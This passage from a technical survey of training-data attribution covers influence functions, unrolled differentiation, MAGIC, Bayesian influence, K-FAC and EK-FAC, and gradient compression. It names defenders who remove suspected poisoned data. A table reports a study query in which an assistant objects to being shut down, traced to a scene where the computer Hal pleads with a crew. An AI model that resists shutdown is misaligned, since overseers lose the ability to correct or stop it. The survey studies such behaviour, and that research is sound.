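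The score is flawed as a forecast of what retraining would do. A data buyer who wants to know what a model would lose without a source needs that forecast, as does a defender who plans to delete suspected poisoned data and retrain. A correlation of 0.98 with the proximal response shows only that the formula closely approximates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, which is easier to predict than the effect of a new training run.

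### The effect through the training run

Another approach drops the minimum altogether and follows one example's effect through the steps of training, a technique called unrolled differentiation. Give the example weight 1 + w throughout training, so that w = −1 removes it, and let r_k be the rate at which the parameters at step k change with w. For gradient descent on batches of B examples with step size η,

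$$r_{k+1}=(I-\eta H_k)\,r_k-\frac{\eta}{B}\,\delta_k\,g_k$$

where H_k is the Hessian on the current batch, g_k is the example's gradient, and δ_k counts how often the example appears in the batch. Each appearance adds a push, and later steps wear the push away, quickly in sharp directions and slowly in flat ones. Nothing here requires convergence. The usual way of computing the result works backwards through training and needs the parameters from every step, which is far too much to store for a large model.

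Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, proposed a cheaper approximation called SOURCE. They cut the run into a few segments and treat the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, a direction with eigenvalue h then gets the factor

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kh}}{h}$$

This is close to 1/h in sharp directions and ηK in flat ones, as is the damped factor 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). For example, a hundred steps of size 0.1 correspond to λ = 0.1. An ordinary damped influence score is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, where the length of training sets the damping rather than convention.

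The segments matter most when training has stages. During a later fine-tuning segment, the effect of a pretraining example is multiplied by e^(−ηKh). If ηK is 10 for the fine-tuning, 90% of the effect survives in a direction with h = 0.01, but almost none survives where h = 1. A standard influence function cannot represent this order because it pools both datasets and assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the combined data.

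SOURCE estimates a training example's average effect over random batch orders. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints, so it took about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same curvature approximation. They report that SOURCE predicts the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or were trained in several stages, but their largest model had only 120 million parameters.

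### The effect on one particular model

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) has a narrower target. It estimates how one specific training run would have ended with different data. The starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice are fixed, so retraining gives a single correct answer.

MAGIC computes the derivative of the query with respect to every example's weight through the whole training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this derivative the metagradient. The computation starts from the query gradient at the last step. At each step, it adds the contribution of the examples in that batch, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. The REPLAY algorithm recomputes earlier training states when they are needed, so the number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

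The standard measure for such predictions is the linear datamodelling score. Models are retrained on subsets of the training data, as Wang and colleagues did to compare damping values, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual query losses. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a LoRA fine-tune of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The best earlier method scored about 0.25 for the image classifier, and the earlier methods did no better than chance for Gemma-2B.

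MAGIC is also a straight-line estimate, so this result helps explain why ordinary influence scores fail. A straight line is accurate enough for small removals, but the usual formula gives the slope of a different function. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, though, because they do not use the exact data order that determined the correct answers.

Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, although the resulting metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data. The predictions become less accurate as the share of data removed grows towards 20%. The method also needs training to be smooth, so that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the metagradient, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps usually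 fix this, but the method then can't account for the data used in those steps.

### The effect on the distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead includes the randomness of training in the definition of influence. Training on a dataset is like drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. An example's influence is the difference in the distribution of the query's value between training with the example and training without it. This difference can be a change in the mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

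These measures can pick out different examples. In a toy regression, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues selected examples whose removal was predicted to reduce this variance, and retraining without them did reduce it.

On this view, leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken, and a low correlation with single reruns says little about the attribution method.

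Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that the unrolled effect approaches the influence formula after long training, except for a component in completely flat directions. The step size must decay, training must converge to a local minimum, and the example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions, but the loss need not be convex. In the two-parameter model, the gradient condition holds at (1, 1) because moving along the curve changes neither the output nor the loss. The proof also requires the non-zero eigenvalues to be bounded away from zero, which is doubtful for large networks because many of their eigenvalues are close to zero. In a small regression network, the correlation between unrolled and influence-function predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. Language model training typically stops long before that stage.

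### The Bayesian influence function

The last alternative replaces the trained model with a cloud of models around it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give each parameter vector a probability that falls as its training loss rises and as it moves away from the trained parameters θ*:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

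Raising the weight of example i makes models that do badly on it less probable. The rate at which this lowers the average query loss is simply a covariance:

$$\mathcal{B}(i,q)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big)$$

The score is positive if the models in the cloud that do badly on the training example also do badly on the query. Kreer and colleagues use the opposite sign.

The sampled models come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from θ*, each step moves the parameters against a gradient from a small batch, pulls them back towards θ*, and adds random noise. After each step, the program records the loss on every training example and query of interest. It calculates the covariances from these losses, typically after running several independent chains of steps, without computing or inverting a Hessian.

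The link to the ordinary score appears if the loss is a quadratic bowl around θ*. The cloud is then a Gaussian with covariance (NH + γI)⁻¹, and to first order

$$\mathcal{B}(i,q)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,g_q^{\top}\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{N}I\Big)^{-1}g_i$$

This is the damped influence score divided by N, with λ = γ/N. The full covariance also contains higher-order terms. In the earlier example of estimating a mean from 1, 2, 3, 10 and 4, the value 4 had zero gradient and therefore no influence on any query. With γ = 0, its Bayesian score for a query of 3 is 0.02, because removing it would leave θ less certain and raise the average loss.

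On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method of Kreer and colleagues matched the linear datamodelling score of EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, within the margin of error. All methods' scores varied considerably between seeds. In their only retraining test on language, which fine-tuned a model with 14 million parameters on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain gradient dot product. The 0.110 was the best value from a wide search over sampling settings, and Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling.

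Which method is faster depends on the task. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the small image network. On the largest language models timed, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster for 400 training sequences and 18 queries, because EK-FAC spends most of its time on an initial fit. With many queries, EK-FAC makes up for the time spent on that fit, whereas every Bayesian draw needs a pass over all the training examples and queries. Nobody checked the scores on these language models against retraining.

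| Method | What it estimates | What to store | Cost per query | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped influence score | A small adjustment of the finished model | Final parameters and a curvature approximation | One inverse product, plus a gradient for each training example | Scores at 52 billion parameters; comparison with the proximal response only in small networks |
| SOURCE | The average effect through training | A few checkpoints, with curvature for each | The influence cost times the number of checkpoints | 120 million parameters |
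| MAGIC | The effect on one exact run | The data order and a few training states | Three to five training runs | 2 billion parameters, with LoRA |
| Distributional influence | The change in the distribution of retrained models | Several trained models | One influence calculation per model | Small regression and digit networks |
| Bayesian influence | The change in the average over nearby models | The losses at every draw | One forward pass per draw, plus a shared sampling run | Scores at 2.8 billion parameters; retraining at 14 million |

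The published accuracy figures for these methods are not directly comparable because the tests differ greatly in difficulty. MAGIC's 0.97 comes from a test in which Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data and kept the random choices fixed, whereas EK-FAC's 0.221 comes from a language test in which Kreer and colleagues removed half the data. EK-FAC's small lead over the gradient dot product in the language test is well within the spread between results.

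## Approximating the inverse Hessian with iterative solvers and Kronecker factors

A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take more than a petabyte. Inverting the matrix directly would take on the order of 5 × 10²¹ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. A 7-billion-parameter model has as many parameters as about 400 such layers.

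The influence formula doesn't need the inverse itself. It needs only an inverse Hessian-vector product, and it needs that once per query:

$$x_q=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q,\qquad \mathcal{I}_\lambda(i,q)=x_q^{\top}g_i$$

With one query and a million training examples, this order takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product and a million dot products. Some methods approximate x_q iteratively, using only Hessian-vector products. Others replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert.

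### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the Fisher information

Nearly all of these methods first swap the Hessian for the Gauss–Newton matrix G. The two differ by the network's own curvature, which G leaves out:

$$H=G+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}r_{ik}\,\nabla^2 f_k(\theta,x_i)$$

Here f_k is the model's k-th raw output, and r_ik is the slope of example i's loss with respect to that output. The extra term nearly vanishes if the model fits every example almost perfectly, because every slope is then near zero. It also vanishes if the outputs are linear in the parameters, as they nearly are in some very wide networks. A language model can't predict ordinary text with near certainty, so its slopes stay well away from zero however long it trains.

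The match is better within layers than between them. Take the earlier model that multiplies its input by ab, stopped at a = b = 0.5:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonals agree because the output is linear in a when b is fixed, and linear in b when a is fixed. *Better Hessians Matter* points out that the Hessian and G also agree within each layer of a network with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They differ only in the entries that link one layer to another, so a method that discards those entries gets the same result whether it starts from G or the Hessian. With smooth activation functions, the agreement within layers is only approximate.

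For a language model, G also equals the Fisher information matrix, the average of squared gradients when the "correct" token comes from the model's own predictions:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x)^{\top}\big],\qquad \hat y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)$$

A program can therefore estimate G from ordinary gradients. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the difference between their raw scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The gradient with respect to that difference has size 0.1 if the program draws the likely token and 0.9 if it draws the other, so its mean square is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The two values no longer match if the program uses the real next token instead of drawing one. If the real token is the likely one, the squared gradient is 0.01, one ninth of the correct value.

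Grosse and colleagues add that the loss must be summed over a text's tokens, not averaged. Averaging over T tokens divides the curvature by T but the squared gradients by T².

### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

Computing x_q is the same as finding the lowest point of a quadratic bowl:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}(G+\lambda I)x-g_q^{\top}x$$

The standard method for large problems of this type is conjugate gradients. It minimises the quadratic along a sequence of directions chosen so that no step undoes the progress of an earlier one. Each step needs an exact product of G with a vector, which requires a pass over the whole training set. If the products are estimated from small batches, the directions lose this property.

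Koh and Liang therefore used LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, which tolerates small batches. It rests on the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds for matrices as well as numbers. Starting from r₀ = g_q, LiSSA repeats

$$r_j=g_q+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}$$

where G̃ is the Gauss–Newton matrix on a fresh batch and α is a step size. After many steps, αr_j approaches x_q. The step size must be small enough that α times the largest damped eigenvalue does not exceed 1.

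The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size, so the flat directions converge slowly, as they did under gradient descent in the earlier two-parameter model. In that model, the largest safe step size without damping is 0.1, and the series needs about 460 terms to reach 99% of its limit in the flat direction. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after J terms acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αJ). An investigator who stops LiSSA early has therefore in effect used more damping than the reported λ.

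Small batches can also make the recursion diverge. Suppose that in one direction, one batch in a hundred has curvature 100 and the rest have none, so the average is 1. A step size of 0.5 would be stable for the average curvature, but on the rare batch the recursion multiplies its current estimate by −49. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows, in theory and in experiments, that LiSSA may not converge if the batch is too small. It also shows how to choose the settings from the largest eigenvalue of G and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). With those settings and enough damping, LiSSA can still run on large models, though the paper recommends it mainly as a check on methods that need less compute.

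Each step of an iterative solver takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate answers often take thousands of steps, and the solver must start again for every new query. The step size also needs careful tuning. In four small tasks, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the step size and that the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1.

### Arnoldi iteration

Arnoldi iteration builds an approximation to the inverse Hessian once and reuses it for many queries. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian and makes each new vector perpendicular to the previous ones. The resulting vectors span a small space that contains good approximations to the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The program keeps those eigenvectors, expresses every gradient in terms of them, and divides each coordinate by the corresponding eigenvalue. In 2022, Schioppa and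 colleagues used this method on image models with 300 million parameters, the largest models to which influence functions had been applied before the work of Grosse and colleagues.

Its weakness is that it drops the flat directions, which the inverse Hessian magnifies most. In the two-parameter model, keeping only the sharp direction would leave example a's score at 0.3 but cut example b's from 5 to zero. When Wang and colleagues restricted influence scores to the sharper directions of two small image classifiers, the scores predicted the results of retraining much less well.

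### K-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, avoids iteration by approximating G with a matrix that is easy to invert. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC first sets every entry of G that links two different layers to zero. Each layer then has its own block, and the program can invert the blocks separately.

Within a layer, K-FAC uses the form of the gradient. A layer with weight matrix W turns its input activations a into outputs s = Wa. If δ is the gradient with respect to those outputs, the gradient with respect to the weights is an outer product:

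$$\nabla_W=\delta a^{\top}$$

For one token in the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, two vectors of 4,096 numbers thus determine all 16.8 million entries of the gradient. Written as one long vector, the gradient is the Kronecker product a ⊗ δ, which contains every entry of a multiplied by every entry of δ. The layer's block of G is the average of this vector times its own transpose. K-FAC then assumes that the activations are statistically independent of the output gradients, so the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

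$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes\delta\delta^{\top}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\big]=A\otimes S$$

The two factors A and S are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with 33.6 million entries between them, in place of 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Inverting the product requires only inverting the factors. If V is the query gradient for this layer, in the shape of the weight matrix, then

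$$(A\otimes S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(V)=\mathrm{vec}\big(S^{-1}VA^{-1}\big)$$

where vec stacks a matrix's columns into one vector. The two inversions take on the order of 10¹¹ operations, and the program does them once per model. Applying them to a query takes about as much work as computing a gradient on a few thousand tokens.

The independence assumption is false for real networks. For example, a rare input feature may always coincide with large output gradients. The factors capture how often the feature appears and how large the gradients are on average, but not the correlation between the two.

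### The eigenvalue correction

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S come from combining each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S, and each eigenvalue is the product of the matching two. There is one eigenvalue per weight, which is few enough to store. EK-FAC therefore keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each product with the measured mean square of the gradient along that direction. If the columns of Q_A and Q_S hold the eigenvectors, the corrected values form a matrix Λ in the shape of W:

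$$\Lambda_{jk}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_S^{\top}\,\nabla_W\,Q_A\big)_{jk}^2\Big]$$

Damping is then simple, since adding λ to G adds λ to every eigenvalue. The whole procedure, as Grosse and colleagues use it, is as follows:

1. Run training text through the model. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own probabilities and compute the gradient of its log-probability. For each layer, record the activations a and the output gradients δ.
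2. Average aaᵀ to get A and δδᵀ to get S.
3. Compute the eigenvectors Q_A and Q_S.
4. Rotate gradients from sampled tokens into these eigenvectors, square every entry, and average the squares to get Λ.
5. Choose λ for each layer.
6. For each query, compute the gradient V and rotate it to Q_SᵀVQ_A. Divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ, giving a matrix Y, and rotate back to X = Q_S Y Q_Aᵀ.
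7. For each candidate training example, compute its gradient, multiply it entry by entry with X, add up the products, and sum over the layers.

Steps 1 to 5 happen once per model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rotations in this form. Grosse and colleagues' printed formulas for steps 4 and 6 have some of the transposes reversed.

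A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a text of T tokens is a sum of T outer products, one per token. If these terms were identical, the curvature would be T times larger than if they were independent. For real text it lies between these extremes, and where it lies depends on the direction in weight space. To account for this, Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent but compute Λ from the full summed gradients, so the corrected eigenvalues reflect the dependence between tokens.

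The drawback is the extra memory needed to store Q_A, Q_S and Λ. In a square layer, they take up three times as much space as the weights. In a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, they take up 5.25 times as much.

### A 2 × 2 layer by hand

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. In half of the samples the input is a = (2, 2), and the output gradient δ is (2, 0) or (−2, 0) with equal probability. In the other half the input is (1, −1), and δ is (0, 1) or (0, −1). The factors are

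$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

A has eigenvalue 4 along (1, 1)/√2 and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1)/√2. S is already diagonal, so its eigenvectors are the axes. With a row for each output and a column for each eigenvector of A, the eigenvalues are

$$\Lambda_{\text{K-FAC}}=\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\Lambda_{\text{EK-FAC}}=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

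K-FAC assigns a curvature of 2 to the top right entry, which pairs the first output with the input direction (1, −1). The two never occur together in the data, so the true curvature is zero. EK-FAC measures this curvature directly and gets zero, and in this example it reproduces G exactly.

Now let the query gradient be V, and let training examples p and q have the gradients shown:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla_p=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla_q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

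A plain dot product gives both examples a score of 2. After rotation, every entry of V is √2. The gradients of p and q each have one non-zero entry, √2, which is in the top right for p and the bottom right for q. With λ = 1, EK-FAC gives p a score of 2/(0 + 1) = 2 and q a score of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. K-FAC reverses the ranking, giving p a score of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 and q a score of 2/(0.5 + 1) = 1.33.

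### What each approximation loses

*Better Hessians Matter* measures these losses by adding one approximation at a time and checking the scores against retraining. Its networks had eight layers of 16 units, small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. They were trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and each setting took about 5,000 retraining runs. The table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total fall in the linear datamodelling score between the exact Hessian and K-FAC.

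| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G did the most harm, although it accounted for under 4% of the numerical error in the curvature. This is a concern for language models, because developers stop training them long before convergence. It also complicates the standard argument for G, since the exact Hessian predicted the effects of retraining better even in half-trained networks. But these calculations used no damping and discarded the directions with curvature below 0.0001, so the percentages may not carry over to damped scores, let alone to transformers. The correction from K-FAC to EK-FAC is easier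 to recommend, because it helped at every stage and adds little computation.

Bao and colleagues compared the practical methods on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. They used the conjugate gradient scores as the reference and ranked 500 training examples for each of ten queries.

| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
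| Conjugate gradients | Reference | None | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | None | 75 minutes |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.07 | 3.4 hours | 3.9 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | None | 5.8 seconds |

At these speeds, EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradients from the fifth query onwards. The correlations are harder to interpret. LiSSA and conjugate gradients estimate the same quantity, so a correlation of 0.52 between them suggests that at least one had not converged. The table is better evidence for the ordering of the methods than for any single figure.

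More computation reduces LiSSA's error but not EK-FAC's. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods in ASTRA, which multiplies each LiSSA update by the EK-FAC inverse. This evens out the curvature, so flat directions converge almost as fast as sharp ones. One full step from zero gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, with the same step size in every task for which they plotted its progress. It predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC in almost every setting, including a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The gain was largest for an image network with convolution layers, for which EK-FAC needs further assumptions. There the linear datamodelling score rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when they averaged ASTRA scores over several trained models.

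### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, on four pretrained language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They included only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and held all other parameters fixed, including those in the attention layers. The MLP layers contain most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. Bao and colleagues later tested this simplification on their small model, where leaving out the attention weights, a quarter of those analysed, lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.52. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also split each factor into two blocks to halve its memory.

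"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its scores against the proximal Bregman response, the small adjustment of the finished model that influence functions approximate, rather than against retraining. On small regression and image networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC's correlation with this response was similar to LiSSA's. Both did better than the gradient dot product on every task. With several queries, EK-FAC was at least ten times faster than LiSSA, even counting the initial fit. The language-model check used five queries and an approximate solution for the response, and the paper did not repeat it on the three larger models.

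Once the inverse product is fast to compute, the training gradients become the bottleneck. Computing them for the whole pretraining set would take as much compute as pretraining itself, and a naive search would repeat that for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to filter the text with TF-IDF, a search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, and to compute influence for only the top 10,000 sequences. This takes little compute, but it misses any training text that influenced the query without sharing its vocabulary.

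The other remedy, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries at once. All the preconditioned query gradients must fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues stored each one as a product of two thin matrices of rank 32. This takes 1/64 of the space for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and had a negligible effect on the scores. They could then hold hundreds of queries in memory and scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, about 5 billion tokens. They had estimated that 5 million sequences would be enough, for most queries, to match the ten best sequences from the TF-IDF search.

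The top sequences changed with model size:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant objects to being shut down | A history of Anglican bishops in America that contains the word "existing" | A scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a departing crew |
| A word problem about selling clips | A court document about clips on a lift cable | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
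| A binary search program with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in Java |
| A superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" over and over | An article about the motives of self-aware machines |

For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, the most influential sequences often contained the answer, even for the smallest model. In that model, English sequences that strongly influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size.

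Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly. However, the sequences they display are partly selected, because they set aside those whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, and three of the four 52-billion-parameter examples in the table ranked second, third or fourth. They had also checked the approximation's accuracy only at 810 million parameters, so some of the change with model size could also come from the approximation.

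Two further results help investigators interpret such lists. Influence was concentrated, though not in single texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence also depended on word order. A text that mentions "the first President of the United States" before "George Washington" had a high influence on a query that completes the phrase with the name, but almost none when the text reversed the order. Grosse and colleagues caution that this finding concerns influence scores, and that full training might still generalise across the two orders.

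Because EK-FAC treats layers as unrelated, each influence score is a sum of contributions from the layers. On average, these contributions were spread evenly through the 52-billion-parameter network. Scores from only the middle third of the layers tended to reflect the most abstract connections, while those from the top and bottom thirds favoured shared words. Using only the last layer, a common shortcut, would miss much of this influence.

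Other groups have since adopted the method. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes a separate implementation for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines EK-FAC with gradient projection to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that take both images and text, and divides each training example's influence among its phrases and image regions.

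### From a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, but people mostly use fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning keeps the same output format, one can score pretraining texts by applying the ordinary formula to the fine-tuned model. This fails if fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for example to classify reviews as good or bad, because the new model no longer gives next-token probabilities, so it has no pretraining loss to differentiate.

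Bao and colleagues deal with this by linking the two sets of parameters. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss, L_ft, plus a penalty for leaving the pretrained parameters θ_pt:

$$\theta_{ft}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L_{ft}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{pt}\rVert^2$$

α now stands for the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, a small shift in θ_pt moves θ_ft by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ times that shift. Extra weight on a pretraining example shifts θ_pt by −H_pt⁻¹gᵢ, as in the ordinary derivation. Chaining the two gives the multi-stage influence score:

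$$\mathcal{I}_{ms}(i,q)=\alpha\,g_q(\theta_{ft})^{\top}(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{pt}^{-1}\,g_i(\theta_{pt})$$

Bao and colleagues leave out the leading α, which doesn't affect the ranking. The program takes the training gradient at the pretrained parameters, where the pretraining loss exists, and the query gradient at the fine-tuned ones, and it needs an EK-FAC fit for each model. Along an eigenvector of the fine-tuning Hessian with curvature h, a fraction α/(h + α) of the pretraining example's effect survives. With α = 0.1, that is 91% where h = 0.01 and 9% where h = 1, so fine-tuning removes most of the effect in the directions that matter most to the fine-tuning data. SOURCE, the segment-by-segment approximation of training, behaves similarly, but Bao and colleagues could not compare the two because no implementation of SOURCE was available.

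Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. In support of the assumption, Bao and colleagues show that, in each of two models, fine-tuning moved the parameters by no more than 8% of the length of the pretrained parameter vector. That makes the penalty small at the final parameters, but it does not show that fine-tuning would respond to a change in its starting point as the formula predicts.

They tested the score on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking factual questions and searching a set of sentences for those that state the answer. With a damping of 10⁻⁶ or less, the multi-stage score retrieved these sentences better than the ordinary influence score, the gradient dot product and a word-matching search did. With a damping of 10⁻⁴, its advantage over the ordinary score and the dot product nearly disappeared. Even the best results were far from perfect.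 Bao and colleagues had confirmed that the pretraining data mentioned 97% of the answers, but this doesn't show that the model had trained on those particular sentences.

In a case study, dolly-v2-3b, a fine-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters, answered that the fortune cookie originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest multi-stage score says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and describes a very similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article is on the right topic, but this may be largely because Bao and colleagues had already narrowed the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the query. The article also contradicts the answer it supposedly helped to produce, so a high score is not evidence that a source supports the model's answer.

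## Compressing gradients so that a whole corpus can be scored

With EK-FAC, most of the computation goes into the training gradients. A program must either recompute them for each new batch of queries or compute them once and store them. At 16 bits per number, one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB, so a million examples take 16 petabytes. Reading that back at 10 GB per second would take 18 days. Recomputing needs no storage, but *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one pass over pretraining data often costs more than $1 million. Grosse and colleagues shared each pass among hundreds of queries, but any later query needs another pass.

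The usual remedy is to compute each gradient once and store a much smaller version to compare with any later query.

### Random projection

The simplest way to shrink a gradient is to multiply it by a random matrix P with one column per parameter and only k rows. If the entries of P are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/k, then for any two gradients u and v

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Pu)^{\top}(Pv)\big]=u^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[P^{\top}P]\,v=u^{\top}v$$

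Each coordinate of a compressed gradient is a random mixture of all the original coordinates. Multiplying the matching coordinates of two compressed gradients gives the right inner product on average, plus noise, and averaging over k coordinates reduces the noise. For nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error in their cosine is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096, regardless of the number of parameters. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends the argument to all pairs in a set of vectors at once, with k growing only as the logarithm of the number of vectors.

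The noise still matters in a large corpus. Among a million unrelated examples, the highest cosine with the query will be roughly 0.075 by chance. An example whose true cosine is 0.3 stands out, but one at 0.05 is hard to distinguish from the unrelated ones.

An influence score also involves curvature, which projection methods handle in the small space:

$$\mathcal{I}_P(i,q)=(Pg_q)^{\top}\big(PHP^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}(Pg_i)$$

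The matrix to invert now has only k rows and columns. But the lemma doesn't guarantee that this score is close to the original one, because projection mixes sharp and flat directions. Suppose we compress each gradient in the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures 10 and 0.1, to the sum of its two entries. The query gradient becomes 2, examples a and b become 3 and 0.5, and the curvature becomes 10.1. Without damping, a now scores 0.59 and b scores 0.10, although their true scores are 0.3 and 5. The ranking reverses because almost all of the compressed curvature comes from the sharp direction.

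### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built a widely used attribution method on random projection. They replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained parameters. This turns the problem into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. Let φ be the projected gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to example i's correct answer. The score from one model is

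$$\tau_i=\phi_q^{\top}\Big(\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The sum stands in for the Gauss–Newton matrix, and 1 − pᵢ is the residual. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodelling score in the same paper. TRAK did about as well on it as datamodels, a method that fits its scores directly to the results of thousands of retrained models. On average, TRAK used less than a hundredth of the computation. They ran these tests on image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model. The largest language model they applied TRAK to had 300 million parameters. Training several copies of a large pretrained model is hardly feasible.

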